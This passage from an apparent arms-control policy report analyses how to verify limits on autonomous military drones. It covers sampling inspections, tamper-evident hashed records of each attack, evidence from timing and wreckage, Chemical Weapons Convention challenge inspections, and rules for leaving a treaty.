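This is also the chance of detection if an inspector recognises every reactivated drone on sight. Suppose instead that an inspector recognises one only 30 percent of the time. A sample that contains *k* reactivated drones then escapes notice with probability 0.7ᵏ, and the chance of detection is

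*P* = 1 − Σₖ 0.7ᵏ × C(20, *k*) × C(380, 50 − *k*) / C(400, 50) ≈ 54 percent.

The table gives the chance of detection for other numbers.

| Drones reactivated | 50 examined, always recognised | 50 examined, recognised 30% of the time | 100 examined, recognised 30% of the time | All 400 examined, recognised 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 17% | 32% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 54% | 79% | Over 99% |
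| 50 | Over 99% | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |

Sampling is therefore poor at finding a handful of drones and good at finding a large force, which suits Nitze's standard.

Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 raises the chance of finding at least one of the 20 drones from 54 to 79 percent. Doubling the recognition rate to 60 percent has the same effect and may be cheaper. That rate depends mainly on what the owner had to remove. If the owner had to remove the computer, an inspector who opens the hatch will almost always notice if it is back. If the owner had to remove only software, the drone looks the same whether or not the software is back, and the rate is close to zero. Opening all 400 hatches would then achieve almost nothing, and inspectors would have to rely on attestation, which a dishonest owner may be able to defeat.

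Inspectors who are quick to suspect a drone will also accuse honest owners. If they wrongly suspect one untouched drone in 100, they will raise at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of visits to a compliant depot of 50 drones (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4). They would need a second, more reliable check, such as opening the drone completely, before reporting a violation.

The 94 percent chance of detection also depends on drawing the sample from all four sites, and a normal inspection covers only one. Suppose the owner reactivates 20 drones at site A and none elsewhere. Inspectors who choose one site at random and open 50 of its 100 drones will almost certainly find a reactivated one if they pick A, but they pick A only a quarter of the time, so their chance of detection falls to 25 percent. If the owner had reactivated five drones at each site, the same inspection would have had about a 97 percent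 chance of finding one, so an owner trying to avoid detection would reactivate drones at only one site.

To recover the 94 percent, inspectors would have to visit all four sites on the same day and examine 12 or 13 drones at each, with traffic stopped at every site. This would use four of the eight inspections that New START allowed in a year.

### How often to visit

If inspectors come every 45 days, an owner that can refit all its computers in 33 days can start the morning after they leave and finish before they return. Visits therefore have to be unpredictable. New START's limit of two visits a year to the same place made visits more predictable, because after the second one the owner knew that inspectors would not return there until the next year. A drone agreement with only four depots should drop this limit.

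Suppose that eight inspections fall on random days of the year, that the owner works at all four sites at once, and that any visit during the work exposes it. If the work takes *T* days, the chance that at least one visit falls in that time is

1 − (1 − *T*/365)⁸.

By Nitze's standard, the visit also has to come early enough for a response. The last column is again based on the neighbour needing 60 days to respond, so the visit has to take place at least 60 days before the work ends. All the times are assumptions.

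| What the owner has to do | Time needed | Chance of a visit before it finishes | Chance of a visit in time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload software | 3.3 days | 7% | None |
| Refit computers with ten teams | 33 days | 53% | None |
| Wait for new batteries | 90 days | 90% | 50% |
| Refit computers, with 50 new ones arriving a month | 222 days | Over 99% | 99% |

The assumption that any visit exposes the work is reasonable for refitted computers but much too optimistic for reloaded software. When computers are refitted, ten teams restore a total of 12 drones a day, or 24 by the end of the second day, and a sample of 50 drawn from all four sites would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time.

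More visits help only if the response is fast enough. If the neighbour could cut its response time to 10 days by preparing in advance, inspectors would have to find a 33-day refit within its first 23 days. To have a 90 percent chance of arriving in that time, they would need 36 visits a year, about one every ten days. If the response took 60 days, no number of visits would be enough.

Cameras that report daily could replace most of those visits, because they might cut detection time to about a day. That would meet Nitze's standard for the 33-day refit, since detection and a 10-day response would together take about 11 days. The cameras would not help against software that the owner can reload in three days. Inspectors also cannot seal the hatches of the 100 drones still in service, because their crews fly them.

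## Checking human control over the systems that stay in use

The state in the invented example may keep 100 drones if crews fly them by remote control. Changing a setting would let those drones choose their own targets. Inspections at their bases could not rule this out, because the owner could change the setting or the software as soon as the inspectors left.

The parties can still check how the drones attack. They could require the owner to keep a sealed record of every attack and open it later, or infer how the drones attacked from their behaviour and wreckage. Both methods work only once there is an attack to examine, but in peacetime the owner could offer some reassurance by recording its live exercises the same way.

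### Sealing a record of every attack

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that an accountable operator should control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, under the authority of an accountable commander, and that the owner should keep evidence of this. In their scheme, the control station records:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a second video of the console, with the operator's hands on the controls
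- the commands that the console received
- codes that identify the operator and the commander, which might sit in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work

In the version Altmann described in 2024, the record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. The weapon separately records events such as a missile launch and when they happened. The owner keeps both records, because an enemy could use live information from the battlefield.

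An owner that holds the only copy could alter it before showing it to anyone. The scheme prevents this with a cryptographic hash, the same kind of code that would reveal a change to a declared software version. If *r* is the record and *H* the hash function, the code is

*h* = *H*(*r*).

The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte code for a record of any length. Thirty seconds of video, at an assumed 5 megabits a second, comes to about 19 megabytes, and its code is still 32 bytes. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code. Finding two records with the same code would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is not feasible. This matters because the owner makes the records and could otherwise prepare a true one and a false one with the same code.

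Rival states may not trust the same hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) suggests that Russia might prefer its own national standard while the United States uses SHA-256. Their devices could compute both hashes, and a forger would then have to break both functions.

A device at the console computes the hash and stores it with the time of the attack order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know its hardware and software, unlike those of a black box. They call the hash and time stamp together a "use of force identifier". Immediately after the order, the console sends this identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. If *t*₁ is the time of the order and *t*₂ the time of firing, a remotely controlled attack requires

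*t*₁ < *t*₂.

If the owner fabricated an order afterwards, its timestamp would be too late. The identifier in the weapon's box also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. The clocks in the two boxes must agree closely because the order and the shot may be less than a second apart.

Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically, confirm that the boxes worked and that the owner had installed them properly, and download the identifiers. Altmann would also let control stations send the identifiers to a national server that the treaty body could read remotely. According to Gubrud and Altmann, anyone who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show when and how often the owner had attacked, so an army would want to delay the downloads during a campaign.

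Months later, but probably within about a year, the treaty body would ask for the original records of some attacks. It could choose the attacks at random or because another party had raised doubts. It would hash each record and compare the result with the hash it already held.

The drones in the example need a different procedure because they destroy themselves, and any box on board, when they hit the target. Altmann would have them send their data before impact to the control station, which would compute and store both codes.

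### One attack from command to audit

Suppose an operator at base E is flying drone 417 towards a group of armoured vehicles. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Time | What happens | What the owner or treaty body then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05 | The operator sees a vehicle on the screen and places the cursor on it | The console saves the drone's video, the cursor's movement and the view of the operator's hands |
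| 14:03:21 | The operator orders the attack, with the commander's key in place | The glass box computes the first hash, stamps it with the time and sends the identifier to the drone |
| 14:03:22 | The drone starts its dive and keeps sending video and the state of its warhead | The console saves this as the drone's own record |
| 14:03:30 | The drone hits the vehicle and the link goes dead | The glass box computes and stamps the second hash |
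| Day 20 | Inspectors visit base E | The treaty body has both identifiers |
| Month 8 | The treaty body picks this attack at random | The state hands over both records, and inspectors compute the hashes again |

If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since 14:03:30 on the day of the attack. The inspectors can then watch what the operator saw. The vehicle was under the cursor for 16 seconds before the operator gave the order, and the drone hit it nine seconds later. If the drone had attacked without an operator's order and the state had staged the operator's footage that evening, the identifier would carry an evening time stamp.

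A matching hash shows that the record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was made. An owner might run a staged video at the console while the drone found and attacked targets by itself elsewhere. That would be hard to do well, because the owner would not know in advance which vehicle the drone would choose, and the attacked side may have photographs of the wreck. An easier trick is to let the drone send genuine video and choose its own target while an operator presses a disconnected button, which would produce a record that looks almost perfect. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only for a trail that is hard to forge.

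They also expect that a state could reveal verified details selectively. A single hash would not allow this, because inspectors can check it only against the whole record. The box would have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately. It would also have to add a random number to each short item before hashing it, since otherwise anyone could identify one of six operators by hashing all six identity codes and comparing the results.

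### Who controls the glass box

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a proposal about the records that civilian AI systems keep, attributes the value of an aircraft's flight recorder to the fact that people other than the operator build it, seal it and control how it is opened and read. A logbook may be accurate, but it rests on the crew's word. A glass box that the owner built, installed and repaired would be closer to a logbook than to a flight recorder, even with a published design, because inspectors would still have to establish that the box in front of them followed the design.

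Nuclear inspectors have not solved the problem of detecting tampering even in much simpler devices. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors under New START mainly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little to find out whether anyone had tampered with the software inside. The owner worries that a foreign-designed device inside its weapon might store or transmit secrets. To address both concerns, the treaty body could supply a large batch of identical devices, from which each side would pick some at random to take apart. This would give both sides confidence in the devices at installation, but the devices would then spend months on the owner's bases, so the inspectors would also need seals and repeat visits.

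### What an outsider can observe

Kallenborn would look for evidence that does not depend on the owner's records. A remote operator needs time to receive the picture, think and send a command, while a computer on the drone can respond in a fraction of a second. Sensors near the battlefield might measure this difference. A fast reaction alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone may dodge fire automatically but attack only targets its pilot chose. It would be stronger evidence if a drone abandoned one target and switched to another faster than any operator could have ordered.

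The number of simultaneous attacks is easier to observe. Suppose a neighbour records 60 attacks in 90 seconds and believes that six operators were on duty. If *a* is the number of operators, *T* the period and *n* the number of attacks, the average time an operator had for each attack was

*aT* / *n* = 6 × 90 / 60 = 9 seconds.

Nine seconds is very little time to find a vehicle, check that it is military, look for civilians, order the attack and steer the drone into the vehicle. If steering each dive by hand takes 20 seconds (another assumption), the six operators could have flown at most 27 of the 60 dives, so software must have guided at least 33.

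But guiding a dive is different from choosing the target. The operators might have designated all 60 vehicles earlier, from reconnaissance images, and used the 90 seconds only to launch. Kallenborn points out that drones can also follow preprogrammed routes to fixed coordinates, a form of autonomy that worries arms controllers much less. The neighbour may also have miscounted the operators. If there were 40, each attack would have had a full minute of an operator's time.

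The calculation therefore gives the neighbour good reason to ask for the records. If the owner kept them, the treaty body could replace the nine-second estimate with the actual time each target was on a screen, and the identity codes would show how many people took part. Altmann would trigger an audit on the same signs, including attacks by more independent groups of drones than the available operators could plausibly control.

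Kallenborn also mentions intercepted orders, public policy, training and doctrine as evidence. These can make an accusation more or less plausible, but they cannot prove what a particular drone did.

### Reading the wreckage

Investigators can learn more from a drone that falls without exploding. Kallenborn recommends recovering its flight logs and images and examining its parts, but each piece of evidence has more than one explanation.

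| What investigators find | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or other receiver | Nobody could steer the drone after launch | A person may have programmed exact coordinates, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no antenna |
| No AI chip | The drone probably could not recognise targets | A small drone may manage with an ordinary processor, and a radar hunter like the Harpy can match signals without AI |
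| An AI chip | The drone may be able to recognise targets | The chip may only help it stay locked on a target that an operator chose |
| Flight logs or video | Which commands the drone received, and when | The owner may have encrypted the data, or the drone may have destroyed them |
| A recognition program and its list of targets | What the drone could attack by itself | The drone may not have used the program that day |

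Investigators found evidence of nearly every kind in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and killed three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that its operators had sent it towards the station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian experts drew this conclusion from the wreckage of that strike and others. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and contained a Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Its memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

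The recognition code is the most important part of this evidence because a drone with no antenna could also have been flying to fixed coordinates. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from the newspaper's photographs, but the account of the code comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw two other drones. The evidence is strong for this type of drone but somewhat weaker for the one that killed them.

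Wreckage found in June 2025 was much more ambiguous, because the drone could have attacked under human control or alone. SCMP's *Drone debris found in Ukraine suggests Russia using new tech from Iran* (2025) describes a Russian drone with an advanced camera, an AI computing platform and a radio link for remote piloting. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors examine which subsystems an AI chip controls. Investigators might learn more by tracing the wiring, since a chip with no path to the steering or the warhead could not have carried out the attack by itself.

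The 100 drones in the example belong to this ambiguous kind. Each has a receiver, a capable computer and a recognition program whichever mode its crew uses, so only surviving logs could show which mode was in use. If the agreement had required the owner to erase the autonomous mode, the owner could easily reinstall it, but finding it in the wreckage would be direct evidence of a violation.

### Jammed links and drones that destroy themselves

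Jamming can make a remotely controlled attack look autonomous, because guidance software may finish the attack after the radio link fails. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use such guidance, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

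If jamming had cut the link to drone 417 at 14:03:24, the console would still hold a genuine record of the operator's choice and order. The drone's own record would end six seconds before impact, so the inspectors could not tell from it whether the drone stayed with the chosen vehicle or switched to another. They would have to compare the operator's video with evidence of what the drone hit. For a weapon that survives its attacks, jamming might also stop the identifier from reaching the weapon's box. Sending the identifier in the same message as the attack order would help, because any weapon that received the order would also have the identifier.

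An agreement could allow a drone to finish an attack on a chosen target but forbid it to pick a new one. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would impose this rule on American uncrewed weapons that lose communications. It would also require records of target selection data and operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after each engagement. The Department of Defense would keep those records, and the bill would give other countries no right to see them.

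In Altmann's variant for drones that dive onto their targets, both hashes come from one device at the owner's console, because no box on the drone survives to provide a separate record. He acknowledges that rules for these weapons still need work. One improvement would be a small sealed chip on the drone that signed its data with a secret key before sending them. The signatures would survive the impact even though the chip would not, and the console could not generate them itself. Such a chip would be a minor expense on a drone that costs $100,000, as in the example, but might not be on a first-person-view drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

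Altmann calls the cost of his scheme negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. That is persuasive for a Reaper, whose crew works at a ground station with recording equipment. A soldier who flies small drones from a trench with goggles would need a new recorder, a camera pointed at the controls and a way to keep both charged. Storing the data would be easy, since a million attacks at 19 megabytes each would fill 19 terabytes, and their hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

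### An operator who approves everything

Neither method can easily detect an operator who is present but makes no real decision. Suppose software marks a vehicle, the operator presses the button two seconds later, and this happens 50 times. Every record would show a hand on the controls, a valid key and time stamps in the right order.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed rules for the decision to attack. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the information is insufficient. The operator might have to perform one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. An auditor could check that both actions took place, but not whether the commander had looked properly at the picture.

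The time between the two actions is useful evidence but can mislead. Two seconds may be enough if the operator has been watching the same vehicle for ten minutes, so the record should start earlier than Altmann proposes. Records of many attacks would be more informative than a record of one, especially if the console also saved the suggestions that the operator rejected. An operator who accepted 50 suggestions out of 50, each within two seconds, was probably not judging them. Nobody could conclude this from the attacks alone, because rejected targets leave no trace on the battlefield.

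### Missing records and missing wreckage

An owner that switched a drone to autonomous attack could keep its attacks out of the database by disconnecting the glass box, and random audits could not find them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers putting verification into the AI chips of military drones, notes that an owner could likewise stop the verification at any moment, or replace the chip when war broke out. The paper suggests that such an arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind when the other stopped.

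Because each drone in the example can attack only once, the treaty body could also count what is missing. Suppose the owner started a campaign with 100 drones and has 21 left. It has 60 recorded attacks, used three drones in training and reports that 12 were shot down or crashed:

100 − 21 − 60 − 3 − 12 = 4.

Four drones are unaccounted for. The owner could hide this by reporting 16 losses instead of 12, but the other side may know how many it shot down. This check would not work for a Reaper, which returns to base after an attack, and it weakens in a long war as replacements arrive and losses mount.

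The attacked side can also list the strikes it suffered, with times and places, and ask for the record of each. An attack may become public only long after it happens. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without further human input. The account, from a Ukrainian drone developer, became public only in June 2026, and the government has not confirmed it. According to the article, attacks of this kind may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. A treaty would therefore have to treat a missing record as a breach, with some allowance for consoles destroyed in the fighting.

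The location of the wreckage matters as much as its contents, because whoever controls the ground can collect it. The Zaporizhzhia drones fell in a city that Ukraine controlled. If the attacker's troops had taken the ground that night, they could have removed the debris and left investigators with photographs at best. Debris held by the attacked side raises a different doubt, because that side could alter a memory chip or exaggerate what it found. Neutral experts could reduce that doubt by examining the debris early and copying its memory before anyone else worked on it. In most attacks nobody does this, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved.

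If an attacker disconnected the box, cut the radio link and recovered the wreckage, neither method would reveal much about a single attack. Sixty such attacks would be harder to hide, since the neighbour could still count and time them.

### Trials so far

No government or laboratory appears to have published a trial of the glass box. In 2024 Altmann called for simulations of the boxes, the algorithms and the communications with the treaty body, and for a systematic study of how states might cheat. He wanted hardware tests to follow, modeled on the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries rehearsed inspections of nuclear warhead dismantlement.

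The nearest thing to a prototype is sample code in *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a 2026 post on a website for software developers. The group behind it, which describes itself as a standards organisation, adapted the code from a system for recording automated financial trades. The code logs each strike that an AI system recommends and requires exactly one human response to each, such as approval or rejection. The sealed record includes how long the commander spent on the review. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so deleting an entry would break the chain. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme lacks these features but could adopt them.

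The code falls far short of a glass box, however. It covers the commander's side of the decision but includes no device on the weapon to confirm when it fired. Its digital signature function is a simplified stand-in, and there is no sign that any armed force uses the code.

In September 2026, governments had a chance to create some demand for such records. Three days before the expert group adopted its report, Human Rights Watch urged states, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to keep the draft's provisions requiring autonomous weapons to be traceable. According to Brazil, the final text dropped that requirement.

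Two friendly armies could run a first trial without waiting for a treaty. They could fit recording boxes to a few dozen drones for an exercise, have one side switch some of them to autonomous attack, and count how many of those the other side's inspectors could identify from the records and wreckage.

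## Responding to a suspected or announced reactivation

If inspectors find 20 drones missing from a depot, the owner may be cheating, or it may have announced the removal weeks earlier. An agreement therefore needs rules for permitted returns to service, suspected secret returns, and the withdrawn weapons of a state that leaves the agreement. States have repeatedly used the exit clauses of past treaties, but they have never used the strongest inspection right, the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

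### A return that the agreement permits

An owner may have a legitimate reason to bring back some withdrawn drones for a while, such as testing its own air defences against them. The CFE Treaty's rule for stored tanks, with 42 days' notice and a return within another 42, could work for drones in four steps:

1. The owner sends the other parties the serial numbers, the dates, the purpose and the place where it will use the drones.
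2. When the notice period ends, inspectors open the seals and check the serial numbers as the drones leave.
3. The drones stay at the declared place. If the owner loads a new target-selection program, it may also have to carry out a legal review.
4. Inspectors check and reseal the drones on their return. Any drone still missing after the last day counts as a suspected violation.

Because the neighbour learns of the return at once, it needs only enough time to respond. How much time it gets depends on whether the owner may work on the drones during the notice period. If *N* is the notice period and *T* the reactivation time, the drones are ready after

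max(*N*, *T*) if the owner may start work immediately, or *N* + *T* if it must wait.

In an invented example with assumed times, the owner must give 42 days' notice and the refit takes 33 days. The drones are ready after 42 days if the refit can take place during the notice period, or after 75 if it can start only when that period ends. A neighbour that needs 60 days to respond has enough time only in the second case. If the owner only has to reload software, which takes about three days, the drones are ready in 45 days at most, so the notice period itself would have to be close to 60 days.

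A cap on how many weapons can be out of storage at once also helps. The CFE Treaty let each alliance have about 16 percent of its stored tanks out at one time, provided it gave notice. The same share of 400 stored drones is 63, so an owner with another 100 that never left service could have 163 in use.

Frequent notices can also make a neighbour less alert. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before its surprise attack in October 1973, and the Israelis had grown used to them. An annual limit on notices would reduce this danger.

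### A suspected secret reactivation

A party to the CFE Treaty could raise a suspicion in the joint commission, but the commission decided by consensus, so the accused state could block any finding against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines and gives the accused state no such veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a party ask another directly for an explanation, which the other must give within 10 days. The party can also ask through the OPCW's Executive Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours. The other party then has 10 days to answer, and the Council has 24 hours to pass the answer back. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party can ask for more, and the Council may have experts examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the party can request a special session of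 all members.

A party can also skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, 31 out of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspection team may not include nationals of either state.

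If the inspectors arrive as early as the rules allow, the timetable in the convention's annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, is as follows.

| Hours after the accused state learns which site | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | The accused state has started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors are at the perimeter |
| 120 | The inspectors have access inside, even if the two sides disagreed about where the perimeter runs |

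Access to most declared sites is faster and could come about 39 hours after the warning. Five days is tolerable for an undeclared chemical plant, because inspectors can sample soil, air and waste water and may find traces of what the owner removed, but it is far too long for drones. In 120 hours, ten teams that need two hours per drone could delete the autonomous program from 600 drones, more than the state in the example owns. Five lorries could also empty a depot of 100 drones before anyone had to start recording traffic. A technician could even carry a flight computer out in a pocket, because inspectors may not search people or private cars as they leave.

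New START's rule that the host must halt movements within an hour would stop the lorries, and seals on the hatches would show whether anyone had reached the computers.

The convention also gives the accused state a right called managed access. The state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. The computers in a drone depot hold the evidence, which is usually not the case in a chemical plant. A drone agreement would therefore have to exclude flight computers from the equipment that an owner may cover, or at least let inspectors compare the hash of the installed program with the declared hash.

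No state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged use either. Governments asked instead for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

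States have often accused others of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran without requesting an inspection. In April 2018 a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead. In November 2026 the UK government, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

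The right to request an inspection might still deter some cheating, and counting inspections would not reveal that effect. But governments that have preferred air strikes, public accusations and improvised missions probably find the procedure unattractive. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and an inspection that finds nothing after five days' warning would seem to clear the accused.

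Readiness for inspections is another weakness. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use. In November 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that the OPCW might suspend some monitoring in 2027 because members, above all the United States, had not paid their contributions.

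A drone agreement should rely mainly on random visits, because they don't imply suspicion of any country. Broken seals and missing drones could also trigger automatic visits, as camera failures do. No government would then have to accuse another to get a visit, though one could still demand an inspection based on its own evidence.

If a refit takes 33 days, a response takes 10 and access comes five days after a request, the neighbour has to make its request by day 18. If it first spent 12 days getting an explanation through a council like the OPCW's, it would have to ask for that explanation by day 6.

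### Leaving openly

Treaties usually let a party leave after a set notice period. The CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice, a statement of the events that prompted the decision, and a conference of the parties within 21 days of the notice. The INF Treaty required six months' notice and New START three. A party can also stop complying without leaving, which governments call suspension, or let a treaty expire.

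| Event | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 | Six months | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied |
| Russia suspended New START in February 2023 | None | American support for Ukraine |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on land mines on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026 | Six months | The growing military threat from Russia |
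| New START expired on 5 February 2026 | None needed | The United States objected that the treaty left out China and that Russia was violating it |

When the United States left the INF Treaty, it had long since destroyed its old ground-launched missiles, so it turned to the Tomahawk, a cruise missile its Navy had kept at sea throughout the treaty. It tested a ground-launched version on 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

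The five states leaving the Ottawa Convention had destroyed their stocks, with Finland and Poland each scrapping about a million mines. After leaving, they could legally own mines but would have to make or buy new ones. Finland and Lithuania announced plans in July 2025 to start production the next year, and Poland announced its own production that December. Estonia had said in March 2025 that it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use mines. Because the stocks were gone, rearming would take these countries much longer than the notice period alone.

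When Russia suspended New START, it stopped sending data, notifications and missile telemetry, and the United States responded in kind, according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The US State Department, using national technical means, still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

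In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump first said the offer sounded like a good idea, then called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", as Schneider (2026) reports with approval in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), a State Department official called a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which neither government had confirmed.

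The United States had several ways to expand its deployed nuclear forces with converted and stored weapons. The quickest is to load bombers with nuclear weapons stored at their own bases, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks would take days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarine missiles would take many months. Reopening the submarine launch tubes at the centre of the dispute over conversions could take months or years. Congress provided $62 million for the tubes in July 2025, on condition that the work began after 1 March 2026.

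It is less clear what the United States actually did. Five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But in October the American naval officer Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, counted only 20 of the 24 tubes on each submarine as operational, so the Navy had probably not reopened the closed ones. According to Dir.bg, the United States had not yet decided in February what to do with the converted B-52H bombers.

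The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has started, because the data exchanges ended in 2023. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a Russian state media article, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement in principle does not limit any country's weapons.

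### How common inspection is

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe these endings as part of a longer decline. At a two-day research event in April 2026, they sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight: inspection by an independent body, reports by the states themselves, consultation, and none. About 50 of the agreements, nearly 40 percent, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

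One heading in the analysis refers to 40 percent of regulated *weapons*, but the figure is a share of agreements, so a treaty between two small states counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The analysis sorts agreements by what they provide for, whether or not anyone uses it, so the Chemical Weapons Convention ranks at the top although its challenge inspections have never taken place. The counts also depend on how agreements are classified. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone obliges its members to accept international nuclear inspections, yet the count for that decade is zero, perhaps because the inspections come under separate agreements.

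Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to lost trust between governments. This is plausible, and the events of 2001, when major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, support it. But a list of concluded agreements isn't enough to test the explanation, because it omits failed negotiations. Perhaps fewer verified treaties followed the 1990s partly because that decade's treaties already covered the most obvious subjects. The explanation also shifts within the article from mutual trust to adversaries' fear of undetected cheating, yet states that trust each other have less need of inspectors.

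The count also doesn't show that inspections make agreements last. Showing that would require comparing how long agreements at each level survived, while accounting for the possibility that states choose inspections for the most contested weapons. The INF Treaty and New START both had inspectors, and both ended.

### Exit rules for autonomous weapons

A treaty could require longer notice before a state leaves. Three months would exceed the 60 days that the neighbour in the example needs, provided that the owner left its drones alone until the period ended. Six months would leave more time for talks and for a change of government or mind. But a state that feels threatened may not wait. The Ottawa Convention postpones an exit until the end of any war that the departing state is fighting, so Ukraine could not leave in the usual way. In July 2025 it declared a suspension instead, which the convention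 does not provide for. A very strict exit clause may therefore encourage states to ignore it, or not to join the treaty at all.

The details of the withdrawal clause matter as much as the length of the notice period. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, halted its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A drone agreement should state that a cancelled notice lapses completely, so that a later withdrawal requires the full notice period. It should also have no end date, because expiry would free every party on the same day without notice or explanation. It should treat suspending participation as a violation, so that a state cannot avoid the notice period by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

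Continuing inspections until the last day of the notice period would give neighbours more warning. Without inspectors, an owner could give 90 days' notice, finish the refit in 33 and have all 400 drones ready while its neighbour still believed it had two months left. If the seals stayed on until day 90, the drones would not be ready until day 123. Drones that need only software, however, would be ready about three days after the seals came off.

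Inspections may fail when they are most needed. In December 2002, weeks before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its frozen nuclear reactor, then expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor within about two months. A departing state may also regard the inspectors as spies for a future enemy. Using inspectors from third countries, as in the chemical weapons rules, would reduce that objection.

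Expelling inspectors at least gives the other parties an unmistakable warning. In the example, it would come about 33 days before the refitted drones were ready, which is enough time for a neighbour that can respond in 10 days but not for one that needs 60. The treaty could also state that an owner that expels inspectors forfeits the rest of its notice period, and that the other parties may respond at once.

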